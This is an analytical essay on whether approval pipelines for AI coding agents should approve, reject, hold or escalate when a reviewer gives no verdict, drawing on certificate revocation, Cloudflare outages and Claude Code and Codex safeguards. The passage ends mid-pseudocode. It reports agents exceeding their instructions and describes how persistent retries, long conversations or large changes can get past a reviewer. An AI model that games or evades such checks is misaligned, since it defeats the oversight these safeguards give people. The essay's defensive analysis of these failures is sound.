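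The 1.7% figure counts every server equally, regardless of traffic, so it may overstate how often checks failed for most people. Logs from Akamai, a content delivery company, recorded no failed requests to about twenty servers over some 60 hours. For a rough calculation, though, suppose 1.7% of checks on harmless connections fail by accident, and one connection in 100,000 involves an attacker who has a revoked certificate and always blocks the check. Hard-fail would then break about 1,700 harmless connections for every attack it stopped. That might be acceptable for online banking, but hardly for reading the news.

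Both sides were partly right. Silence was strong evidence of an attack, making one about 59 times as likely, but attacks were so rare that most silences were still harmless. This can be true even when the requester has complete control over the reviewer.

Some people did choose to reject certificates when a revocation check got no answer. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* recommends a Firefox setting that enforces this behaviour, known as hard-fail, and reports that GRC had used it without a problem since Firefox first offered it. This is encouraging, but we can't learn much from one organisation's experience about how the setting would work on hotel networks or bad connections, or what attackers would do if everyone enabled it.

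### What replaced the live check

Chrome and Firefox eventually avoided the choice by making the live check unnecessary. Chrome stopped making most live checks by default and began sending browsers a regularly updated list of important revocations. An attacker can defeat a live check by blocking it only during the attack, but to defeat the list they have to block updates continuously from the time of the revocation. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* similarly notes that a user who downloads any such list on a trusted network, after the revocation, stays protected on a hostile network later.

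A list helps only with the certificates on it. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, Chrome's recent lists covered about 35,000 of four million revocations, or 1%. Mozilla makes a rival browser, but it has also built a more complete list. Since version 137, desktop Firefox has stored a compressed record of all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs. Firefox updates the record every 12 hours, using about 300 kilobytes of data a day. Mozilla planned to turn off live checks in version 142 for ordinary certificates, for which the authority confirms only control of the domain.

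Certificate authorities have also been closing their status servers. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, announced that the large certificate authority Let's Encrypt had switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year. The shutdown was not a judgment on soft-fail, since the main reason was privacy: each request revealed to the authority which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Other authorities moved more slowly. Google Trust Services announced in *October 2025* (2025) that it had postponed its removal of OCSP to May 2026 because some users needed more time.

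One attempt to make hard-fail workable did not catch on. A site could request a certificate marked Must-Staple, which browsers were meant to refuse unless the site supplied a recent answer from the status server. The site could fetch that answer in advance and reuse it until it expired, so a brief server outage didn't have to lead to a refusal. But in April 2018 Chung and colleagues found the marker on fewer than 30,000 of about 113 million valid certificates. Firefox was the only major browser that enforced it, and neither of the two popular web server programs they tested fully supported it. In *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, Let's Encrypt said it would refuse requests for such certificates from 7 May 2025.

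Shortening certificate lifetimes is the change that comes closest to rejecting on silence. Langley suggested in 2011 that certificates should last only a few days, so that an authority could revoke one by not renewing it. A site would still have a valid certificate during a six-hour outage, but an authority that stayed silent for days would in effect be refusing. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* describes certificates that last 160 hours, though site owners have to choose them. The lifetimes of ordinary certificates are also getting shorter. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives an industry limit of 47 days from March 2029, and Let's Encrypt intends to reduce its own maximum from 90 days to 45 by February 2028.

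An approval pipeline could use the same idea for standing permissions. If an agent needs regular access to a database, the reviewer could approve it for a day at a time and renew the approval each morning. If the reviewer crashed at noon, the agent would keep its access until the next morning, when the permission would lapse if the reviewer was still down. This doesn't work for new commands that nobody could have reviewed in advance. For those, the certificate case is good evidence against treating silence as approval when the requester can block the reviewer. It is weaker evidence for treating silence as rejection, since neither Chrome nor Firefox made hard-fail the default for live checks.

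### Approvals that would have come anyway

The same calculation applies to empty reviews. An approval is evidence that a submission is harmless only to the extent that harmful submissions are less likely than harmless ones to be approved. If a careful reviewer approves 10% of harmful submissions and 98% of harmless ones, its approval lowers the probability that a submission is harmful from 1% to about 0.1%. A reviewer that approves everything unread leaves that probability at 1%. Treating its approval as equivalent to the careful reviewer's therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about ten.

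Chung and colleagues found that six certificate status servers returned "0" to every request for six hours on 29 April 2018. Browsers couldn't interpret this as a valid answer, so it was equivalent to no answer. If the servers had returned a properly signed "good" for every certificate, browsers would have accepted the answers, even though they would have been just as uninformative because they didn't depend on the certificate.

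An empty approval carries no information, so the pipeline must decide from the base rate of bad submissions. With L = 50 and D = 1, approving loses less than rejecting at a base rate of 1%, but more at 3%. The case for rejection therefore depends on the stakes or the base rate being high enough, and the emptiness of the approval is not sufficient on its own.

An empty review can be informative even though its verdict isn't. Reviewers probably skip long and complicated submissions more often than short ones, and those may also be more dangerous. Suppose a reviewer approves 30% of harmful submissions unread, but only 10% of harmless ones. If the pipeline detects an empty approval, it should raise its estimate of the probability of harm to about 2.9%. This is above the 2% threshold, so rejecting the submission has the lower expected loss.

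## The case for approving on silence

The expected-loss calculation can favour approving in a complete outage, when silence is no evidence of harm, but it counts only the submissions. Blocking also affects the service behind the pipeline and the people who have to work with it, and counting those effects strengthens the case for approving on silence.

### When a failed check takes the service down

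Cloudflare carries and inspects traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its products, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score each request by whether it seems to come from a program or a person, and website owners can block requests based on that score. Each request is in effect a submission, and the model's score is one of its reviews.

On 18 November 2025 this reviewer failed and caused an outage across much of the network. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in database permissions that created duplicate entries in a file listing the traits the model uses. The model normally used about 60 traits, but the duplicates put the file over a fixed limit of 200, and the software that handles visitors' requests crashed when it read the file. Errors began shortly before 11:30 UTC, and most traffic didn't flow normally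 again until 14:30.

Visitors to the websites got error pages for three hours, whereas running without bot scores would have let in some extra bots. Sites on an older version of the software stayed up, but every request to them received a score of zero, so those with rules against bots turned away many real people. The software had recorded a missing score as an actual score, much as Cursor recorded a lost connection as a skipped question.

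A second outage followed on 5 December. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed security hole when they switched off an internal tool that ran test rules on traffic. These rules could not block visitors. The software skipped them, as intended, but crashed when it looked for their results and found none. The crash blocked nearly every visitor to the affected customers' sites for about 25 minutes. Those customers accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

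The problem grows with the number of checks. Suppose a service depends on ten checks that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. If only one is set to fail closed, the service is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If all ten are, it is down for about seven hours. A team that adds checks to make its service safer can therefore make it much less dependable without noticing.

After the December outage, Cloudflare promised to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in the critical software that handles traffic. If a file was corrupt, the software would log the error and then either return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan it published two weeks later, says traffic should not have been dropped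 by default when the bot module failed.

These outages are good evidence against letting an optional part of a service stop the whole service. They are weaker evidence about pipelines for code and commands. A pull request can wait in a queue until the afternoon, but Cloudflare has to answer a page request within seconds or the visitor will go elsewhere.

In its account of the finished work, Cloudflare says it prefers to "fail stale", which means carrying on with the last configuration that worked. A service fails open or closed only when that is impossible, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Similarly, if a reviewer's new policy file is unreadable, the reviewer can keep using yesterday's file, but it can't reuse yesterday's verdicts because nobody has judged today's submissions.

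The November outage also included a check that was right to fail closed. Cloudflare's Access product decides who may log in to a company's applications. While it was failing, Prince reports, every unsuccessful login ended at an error page and none of those users reached the application. This inconvenienced staff, but failing open could have admitted anyone who tried to log in. Cloudflare's email filter, by contrast, lost one of its sources of information about senders and kept delivering mail, with less accurate spam detection but no serious harm to customers. A single default would have been wrong for at least one of these checks.

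Failing closed slowed the repair. Cloudflare says that in both outages its own security systems kept staff from tools they needed to fix the problem. In November, customers also had trouble logging in to Cloudflare's dashboard, because the login page used a bot check that was down. The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and in April 2026 more than 200 people practised using them. These backups are closer to the narrow rule for urgent rollbacks than to approval on silence, because someone decided in advance who may get in and how.

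Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the choice between failing open and failing closed as a tradeoff between security and reliability, and notes that people aren't always aware they are making such tradeoffs. That seems to fit both outages. According to Cloudflare, the code in each case relied on its inputs always being valid, so blocking everything was probably not a deliberate choice.

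Failing open is also risky because a team that plans to approve only when the silence is accidental may have to decide before it knows the cause. Prince writes that Cloudflare's staff at first suspected a huge attack, partly because the company's status page happened to go down at the same time. They weren't confident that the file was to blame until 13:37, about two hours after the first errors. The fault was internal, and letting traffic through would have been fine, but the staff couldn't be sure of that at the time.

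### People switch off checks that get in their way

A reviewer gives no protection after users turn it off, and many users of coding agents have turned off at least some of the checks. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking.

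Such a rule may be harmless if it covers only, say, the project's own tests. Most of these rules were much broader. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that are "essentially equivalent in practice", because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with a rule of some kind was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

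OpenAI has seen the same behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that approval prompts frustrate Codex users and often make long background sessions impossible. Some users switch to Full Access mode, where the sandbox blocks nothing, though the model's training still applies. Others exempt broad sets of commands from approval. A "sizable minority" in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

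Both companies published these favourable figures in posts promoting automatic reviewers that they sell. It is also hard to tell from the figures how dangerous the bypassed sessions were. Some developers probably skip the checks inside a disposable container, where an agent can't do much damage.

The figures measure impatience with prompts that worked as designed, not with a reviewer that failed and blocked everything. Still, people who disable a check because it interrupts them would probably also disable one that stops them completely. Trębacz and colleagues designed OpenAI's code reviewer to accept some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms because, they write, a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed".

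A bypass can also outlast the problem that prompted it. Suppose 100 developers share a reviewer that goes down for one hour. If the pipeline fails open, they work 100 developer-hours without review. If it fails closed, and one developer switches the reviewer off and forgets to switch it back on for a month, that developer alone works about 160 hours without review. Failing closed then leaves more work unreviewed, and it also holds up the other 99 developers for the hour.

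This argument is strong, but it depends on the bypass being permanent. If the bypass expired after an hour, which is easy to build, all 100 developers would have to switch off the reviewer to match the exposure from failing open. Some protections can also stay in force during a bypass. In Claude Code, for example, rules that forbid a particular action still apply in the mode that skips permission checks (Anthropic).

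Failing closed also adds far fewer interruptions than the manual approval people were trying to avoid. In OpenAI's snapshot, manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times, and the automatic reviewer led to 3 interruptions. If 1% of its reviews went missing and each one prompted the user, the total would rise to about 10. Few people would disable a reviewer over that, and the pressure to do so comes during an outage, when every action that needs a review stops.

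People may also pay more attention when a system asks them less often. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because a user may reject a safe plan just to change a detail. But it suggests that people who click through many small prompts will still read a request that seems important.

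### When the reviewer gains from delay

Reviewers often have little reason to hurry. A reviewer who approves a bad submission may get the blame, whereas a delay hurts whoever is waiting. If the pipeline treats silence as a rejection, she can block a submission by never answering it, without giving a reason that anyone could dispute. When silence counts as approval, she has to object openly or accept the submission.

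Some laws treat a public authority's silence as approval, which lawyers call tacit approval. The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), known as the Services Directive, covers the permits that countries require from many service businesses. Under Article 13(4), if the authority doesn't respond in time, "authorisation shall be deemed to have been granted".

The European Union directive attaches conditions to this rule. The authority must set a reasonable deadline and publish it in advance. The period starts only when the applicant has submitted every required document, so a business can't get a permit by sending an incomplete application and waiting. In a complex case, the authority can extend the deadline once, for a limited time, but must give its reasons before the original deadline passes. It must also acknowledge each application and state the deadline and the ways to appeal.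 Where the rule applies, the acknowledgement must also say that silence will count as a grant, so both sides know this in advance.

Countries can make arrangements other than tacit approval for overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties. This is sensible, because tacit approval removes the reviewer's reward for delay by moving the risk onto people who may have had no say. A neighbour who would suffer from a badly run business doesn't benefit from a rule that punishes a slow official by letting the business open.

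American law applies a similar default to testing new drugs on people, which is much more dangerous. The trial's sponsor must first send an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, without explicit approval, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold".

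A trial still can't begin on the FDA's silence alone. Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* explains that the sponsor also needs explicit approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects participants.

The FDA can also use a clinical hold to stop a study that has already started. In its response to comments on the rules, the agency explains that holds suit a process that gives reviewers little time to decide whether a study should start or continue. One commenter wanted most holds to take effect only after the sponsor had exhausted every appeal. That would have made approval on silence considerably riskier, because a study that the FDA failed to stop in the first 30 days could have continued through months of appeals.

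Silence also doesn't count as permission for studies that enrol people who can't give informed consent, typically studies of emergency treatments. For these, the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile require written authorisation from the FDA before the study starts, though the agency still has 30 days to answer.

Silence from the FDA probably also means something different from silence in a software pipeline. The agency sends the sponsor an acknowledgement with the date it received the application, so both know it arrived. If the reviewers then say nothing for 30 days, they may well have read it and found no reason to object. When a model reviewer returns nothing for 20 seconds, there is no reason to think it processed the submission at all.

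If a reviewer speaks only to object, its silence is equivalent to an approval. In the earlier example, a careful reviewer's approval lowered the probability of harm from 1% to about 0.1%. If that reviewer is not working a tenth of the time and nobody can tell when, its silence lowers the probability only to about 0.2%. Approval on silence is therefore much safer when the reviewer must first confirm that it is working and has received the submission, although a receipt doesn't prove that anyone read it.

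The argument from delay applies mainly to human reviewers, since a model gains nothing by making people wait. Where it applies, a team could copy the legal safeguards along with the default. For example, a security team might have two working days to object to a routine library update. It could extend the deadline once if it gave a reason, and it could withdraw the update later. If the security team couldn't extend or withdraw, developers could get almost anything through by submitting it on the last afternoon before a holiday.

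### Checks that were never meant to block

Some reviews are only advisory. If a developer can proceed after the reviewer objects, blocking her when the reviewer is silent would give silence more force than an objection. This absurd result occurred by accident in Cloudflare's December outage, and a pipeline designed to fail closed on every check would produce it whenever an advisory reviewer was silent.

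gstack, an open-source collection of instructions for coding agents, handles an advisory review more carefully. A change described in gstack's *feat* (2026) made a Codex review run by default before the agent ships code. If Codex finds problems, the user can have the agent address them or continue anyway. Codex has five minutes to respond. If it times out or returns nothing, the agent informs the user and carries on, because the review is "a quality enhancement, not a prerequisite".

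A developer using gstack can ship without a review, but gstack instructs the agent to log a review only if Codex produced one, so that the dashboard never displays a false "passed" entry. gstack also stores the version of the code with each result, which lets the dashboard detect when a review is out of date.

This design has some gaps. A missing entry doesn't distinguish a review that failed from one that nobody requested, so an explicit "not reviewed" entry would be better. The design also counts any output as a real review, so it doesn't catch empty ones. When a review times out, the change may have been too large, according to gstack's timeout message. A second opinion is likely to be most useful on large changes, but after a timeout gstack also skips a further review in which Codex looks for ways the code could fail. An agent could therefore avoid both reviews unintentionally by submitting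 a lot of code at once.

Claude Code delivers a subagent's report even when the review of it is missing, but it doesn't run an action that has no verdict. When a subagent finishes its part of a job, a classifier model reviews its work and its report before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, Anthropic explains, the report arrives with a note to verify the subagent's work before acting on it. Even a report that the classifier has flagged gets through, with a security warning.

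As with unanswered questions, the lenient default is reasonable because any later command still needs its own review. But it relies on the main agent to heed the note, which is its weak point. If the report wrongly claims that the tests passed, the agent might repeat the claim to the user, and no permission check would catch that.

A label also helps only if its recipient checks for it. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which gives developers access to OpenAI's models, filters harmful content. Microsoft advises developers to check one field to see whether the filter stopped a response, and to check separately that the filter's results contain no error. This suggests that an application may receive a response along with a sign that the filter failed. If the developer checks only the first field, the application could display unfiltered text as though it had passed.

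Whether that is acceptable depends on the application. In a tool that drafts internal memos, an unfiltered paragraph will rarely do much harm before somebody reads it. In a chat service for children, the developer should probably treat the filter as a required review and withhold the response whenever the filter reports an error.

### Four conditions for letting silence pass

Approving on silence is easiest to defend when a wrong approval does little harm or is easy to reverse, another safeguard remains, people can see that no review took place, and the requester can't cause the silence. The cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

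| Case | Low or reversible harm | Second safeguard | Visible label | Requester can't cause the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's bot scores | Mostly | Other security checks | An entry in a log | True of the November fault |
| EU service permits | Varies by permit | Article 13 requires none | The applicant knows in advance | Mostly, as the clock starts with a complete application |
| US drug trials | No | Review board, later holds | Both sides know the date | Mostly |
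| gstack's Codex review | Varies by change | Varies by project | The user gets a message, but the log has no entry | No |
| Claude Code's subagent reports | Mostly | Review of later actions | A note to the main agent | Unclear |
| Azure's content filter | Varies by application | Varies by application | Only if the developer checks | Unclear |

Drug trials don't meet the low-harm condition, since a bad trial can kill someone. The law compensates with a second reviewer whose silence doesn't count as approval, and with a power to stop the trial at any time. A pipeline that approves risky submissions on silence would need comparably strong safeguards, not just a log entry that somebody might read a week later.

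gstack lacks the last condition because a large change can use up the reviewer's five minutes. Browsers that accepted a certificate when the revocation check failed lacked it too, with an attacker who could block the check at will. A visible label doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker who needs only one approval won't mind if the log later describes it as unreviewed. Approving is still tolerable for gstack as long as another review or a good test suite stands between the code and its users, but a team that relies on Codex alone should probably treat a timeout on a large change as a reason to split the change up.

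Labels take the least work of any condition, but they are also the easiest to leave out. When Claude Code let unanswered questions time out, users who came back to a finished job could have benefited from a clear statement of which decisions nobody had made. The old Cloudflare software was worse because it gave unscored traffic a score that looked real.

The commands that coding agents send for review fall short on most of these conditions. These are commands that a sandbox couldn't contain, so there is often no second safeguard, and some of them permanently delete or publish things. A long conversation can also keep the reviewer from answering, and the agent has some control over the conversation's length. An automated style check on a pull request fits the conditions much better. If it fails to answer, the worst outcome is untidy code, which a colleague can notice before the merge and anyone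 can fix afterward.

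## Holding, retrying and escalating

When a reviewer doesn't answer, running the submission may be dangerous and blocking it may be disruptive. The pipeline can instead hold the submission while it tries the reviewer again or asks someone else. Holding takes time, and it helps only if the eventual review leads to a better decision than the default.

### Chow's third option

The theory behind this choice comes from research on machine recognition of patterns, such as printed characters. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for when a machine should leave a pattern unclassified, and works out how the share of patterns left unclassified relates to the share misclassified.

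Suppose a machine reading a smudged digit assigns a 60% probability to "3" and 40% to "8". If a mistake costs ten times as much as having a clerk read the digit, guessing "3" has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4, while the clerk costs 1, so the machine should leave the digit to the clerk. With these costs, it should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

This is known as the reject option, a confusing name here because "reject" means withholding a decision, not blocking something. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew out of it. A model typically declines when it is likely to be wrong, and a human expert can then decide. Declining creates extra work, and *Learning with Rejection* gives the everyday examples of ordering more medical tests and transferring a caller from an automated phone system to a person.

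*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents built on language models. If a mistake costs R times as much as the human labour of handling the case, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. With R = 10, the threshold is again 90%. The only cost of escalating in the formula is the person's time, so it assumes that the person always gets the answer right.

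A machine that declines to decide gives some information about the case. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish cases that are ambiguous from cases unlike anything in the model's training data, and either would be a good reason to involve an expert. A timeout during an outage gives no such information, so it makes sense to let a reviewer return "unsure" as an explicit answer. The pipeline can then send those submissions to a person immediately and hold the ones caught in an outage until the reviewer is working again.

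### When a second review is worth its cost

In the earlier example, 50 of 248 unanswered submissions were harmful, so q was about 20%. The loss was L = 50 for a false approval and D = 1 for a false rejection, so blocking was clearly the better choice. If the submissions were repairs that customers needed the same day, D might be 20 instead. The table compares the expected loss per submission for both values of D.

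| Choice | D = 20 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Reject | 16.0 | 0.8 |
| Escalate to a reviewer who catches 89% of harmful submissions | 1.1 plus the cost of the review | 1.1 plus the cost of the review |
| Escalate to a reviewer who catches 13.6% | 8.7 plus the cost of the review | 8.7 plus the cost of the review |

The escalation figures come from the harmful submissions that the second reviewer misses. A reviewer who catches 89% misses 11%, so 0.11 × 10.1, or about 1.1, harmful submissions get through.

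With D = 20, escalating to the better reviewer is the best choice as long as the review adds a loss of less than about 9, including the reviewer's time and the harm from the delay. The weaker reviewer reduces the loss by only 1.4 compared with approving everything, so a review that adds 2 would be a waste. With D = 1, rejecting leads to a smaller loss than escalating to the better reviewer, even if the review itself adds no loss. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when both kinds of error do serious harm and the next reviewer is accurate.

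These figures assume that the second reviewer never blocks a harmless submission. If it blocks a share f of them, the loss rises by f(1 − q)D, or about 16f when D = 20. The full version of Claude Code's reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's sample of 10,000 real tool calls, which would add 0.06 to the loss. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5%, which would add 1.4. The submissions that a pipeline escalates are probably harder to judge than everyday traffic, so the loss could rise by more than this.

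### Who is left to ask

The two catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the lower one for people and the higher one for auto mode. A research vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. The 89% catch rate is for clearly dangerous commands. The reviewer caught 83% of the 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. At that rate, the loss would rise from 1.1 to 1.7, and escalating to the reviewer would still be the best choice at D = 20.

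A bigger problem is that the better reviewer in the table is a model, and in many pipelines the model is the reviewer that has just failed. A person who reviews instead may do no better than the testers, whose catch rate of about 17% early in a session would give a loss of 8.4. After fifty or more prompts, their catch rate of about 5% would give a loss of 9.6, which is hardly better than approving everything.

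People also added little to the model's judgement in this experiment. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. It missed 116 commands, and testers blocked only 6 of those, or about 5%. If their successes had been independent of the model's, they should have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but people and the model seem to have tended to miss the same commands.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

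None of this measures how a person responds to one escalated command a day, clearly marked as unreviewed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Since Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but very few permission prompts, an escalation should probably look more like a plan. It should explain what the command will do, what the user asked for, and why there is no verdict.

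Closer scrutiny may also lead to more false rejections. If a reviewer refused 39% of harmless escalated submissions, this would add 6.2 to the loss. Even if the reviewer also caught 89% of the harmful ones, the total loss would be 7.3 before the cost of the review. That is still better than approving everything, but no longer by a wide margin.

### The queue for people fills up

Suppose a pipeline sends out 24,000 reviews a day, and about 100 of them normally get no verdict. A team that can handle 200 cases a day copes easily. Then the reviewer goes down for an hour and another 1,000 submissions go unanswered. The team has room for 100 extra cases a day, so it needs ten days to catch up.

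Review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more code, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a cap on total reviewer time, shows that a temporary overload produces a limited backlog, but the backlog grows without bound if the average load exceeds capacity. In the example, one such outage a week would raise the average load to about 243 cases a day against a capacity of 200, and the team would never catch up.

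Whether a case is worth escalating therefore depends on how many are already waiting, a point that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also makes about experts who help language models. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) work out the best policy for such a queue. In their mathematical model, software scores each task for risk and either handles it automatically or sends it to a fixed team. As the queue grows, the policy sends only riskier tasks to the team, but when the software becomes less reliable, it sends more tasks. In a bad week, both happen at once, and above a certain load no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely.

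That result should be applied with care here, because it comes from a setting where the software still decides any task that doesn't reach the team. A pipeline whose reviewer has crashed has no such decision to use. When the queue is full, the threshold for escalating a submission to a person should rise, but a full queue is not evidence that the remaining submissions are safe to run. Those submissions need a default, which for risky commands should normally be rejection after a fixed time.

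A team can also close more cases in a day than it can judge well. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who know that each minute spent on one draft delays every other task. They check fewer drafts when the queue is long, which is often when the drafts are hardest.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens when reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a limit, such as 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. With a limit of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews. In a test with 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard, the safest policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

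An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time when 50 harmless actions came before it. A policy that escalated 26% of routine actions let none through until the attacker had sent about 100 actions.

Turan assumed the rate at which reviewers tire rather than measuring it, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact numbers. Anthropic's testers also got worse with practice, although they started at about 17% rather than 100%. A reviewer who starts that low has less room to decline, but is also less useful to ask.

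### Waiting for the reviewer to recover

Most of the 1,000 submissions from the outage don't need human review. If the model reviewer can handle 1,500 reviews an hour and normally receives 1,000, it can clear the backlog within two hours of coming back. The team keeps its 200 places for submissions that can't wait and for isolated failures, which are more likely to signal harm. Someone has to stagger the retries, because sending them all at once could bring the reviewer down again.

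A common way to stagger retries is exponential backoff, in which the wait grows after each failed attempt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses it to retry most temporary failures in its model requests up to ten times. It doesn't retry a request that failed because of a faulty security certificate, since the next attempt would fail for the same reason. It also doesn't retry after Claude has completed a command in the response, because a retry could run the command twice.

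A pipeline can safely request the same review again because a review changes nothing. But an approved command may change something each time it runs, so if the connection drops after the command starts, the pipeline should check whether it ran before trying it again.

While a submission waits, something outside the agent has to keep it from running. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as recording a pending approval, notifying whoever has the authority to decide, and suspending the agent until that person or program responds. An instruction in the conversation is a weaker hold. Claude Code's reviewer respects a message such as "wait until I review before deploying", but Anthropic warns that this instruction can stop applying if Claude Code shortens the conversation and removes the message. A permission rule that forbids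 the action doesn't have this problem.

The agent can do other work in the meantime. Anthropic suggests continuing with read-only tasks and returning to the blocked action later. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a stronger response to a large number of escalations, which is to narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. Narrowing the agent's permissions reduces the number of new cases. During an outage, for example, a pipeline could confine agents to their sandboxes, where they need no approval. Work that depends on a held submission should also wait, or the agent may spend an hour writing code for a database change that never happens.

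### Circuit breakers

An agent that is blocked repeatedly may be confused, or it may be working towards something the user doesn't want. A circuit breaker stops the agent after a set number of blocks. Claude Code's trips after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex's trips after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews of the same turn. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

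The difference shows up in long sessions. If the reviewer denies every sixth action, Codex never stops the agent, because no run of 50 reviews contains more than nine denials. Claude Code stops it after 120 reviewed actions. An honest agent is unlikely to reach Claude Code's total of 20 denials by chance. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, 20 wrong blocks would take about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, in which case wrong blocks would accumulate much faster.

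Breakers are useful because each new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. The reviewer missed 17% of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's small sample of real ones. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time and within ten attempts 84% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a reviewer that catches one dangerous action will probably catch a slightly different version of it. Still, the calculation is a good reason to retry missing verdicts but never rejections.

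The two products also respond differently when the breaker trips. Codex ends the turn. Claude Code pauses auto mode and starts asking the user for approval, then resumes auto mode once the user approves the action. This lets the work continue, but a persistent agent is now reviewed by the user, who may be a weaker reviewer. In the tester study, people approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked. A user who has just learned that the reviewer blocked three actions in a row should be more suspicious than a tester in a routine session, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

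Codex is stricter about this, because its reviewer checks an action again even after the user has overridden a denial. Its breaker looks less careful in one respect. According to OpenAI, any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, which taken literally includes a timeout. An agent that gets two denials, a timeout and two more denials would not reach the limit of three, although it would eventually reach the limit of ten.

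Missing verdicts need a separate breaker because they usually indicate a broken reviewer rather than a misbehaving agent. When Claude Code denies an action because Anthropic's server gave no verdict, it tells Claude whether one retry could help. It also waits before some of these denials to delay the next attempt. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the turn. If 1% of reviews went missing at random, three in a row would all be missing only once in a million sequences, so ten in a row almost certainly means an outage or a problem with that conversation. Versions before 2.1.280 had no such limit, so an agent could keep requesting reviews indefinitely while the reviewer was down.

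### When nobody is there to ask

Escalation to a person works only if someone is available. Nuro, which Anthropic presents as a customer, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and reviews their finished pull requests in the morning. If an agent needs a decision at 2 a.m., the sensible options are to hold the action until morning or continue without taking it.

Claude Code's behaviour in an unattended run depends on what went wrong. The table assumes that the developer hasn't supplied a program to answer permission prompts.

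| Problem | With a user present | In an unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | Claude Code asks the user | The action doesn't run, and the agent keeps working |
| Conversation too long for Claude Code's own reviewing model | Claude Code asks the user | The action doesn't run, and the agent keeps working |
| Ten responses in a row without a verdict from the server | The turn ends with a warning | The run ends with an error |

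The first row has changed. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said that Claude Code would end an unattended run that reached the limit on blocks. According to its current documentation, the run continues. This is convenient for long jobs, because one forbidden action no longer stops the remaining work. But the breaker no longer limits how many times an unattended agent can try, and nobody is watching to notice the attempts.

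A team that runs agents overnight could restore the limit with a small program that counts denials and stops the run. It could also answer the permission prompts with a program that queues each action for the morning. Or it could use Claude Code's "don't ask" mode, which denies everything that would have prompted the user, including the agent's own questions. This mode suits jobs whose actions the developer can list in advance.

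The time limit on a held submission should take working hours into account. With a four-hour limit, a submission held at 2 a.m. expires at 6 a.m., before anyone arrives. A ten-hour limit would keep it until noon, so someone could review it that morning.

### The whole procedure

The steps fit into a short program, written for risky submissions such as commands that leave the sandbox. For a purely advisory check, the last line could be `RUN`.

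```
decide(submission):
    id = hash(submission)
    hold(submission)                  # it can't run while held
    expiry = now + 10 hours

    while now < expiry:
        if signed_override(id):
            log(id, "not reviewed: overridden", signer, reason)
            return RUN

        verdict = none
        if queued_for_person(id):
            verdict = answer_from_person(id)    # none until someone answers
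        else if reviewer_is_up() and tries_since_recovery(id) < 2:
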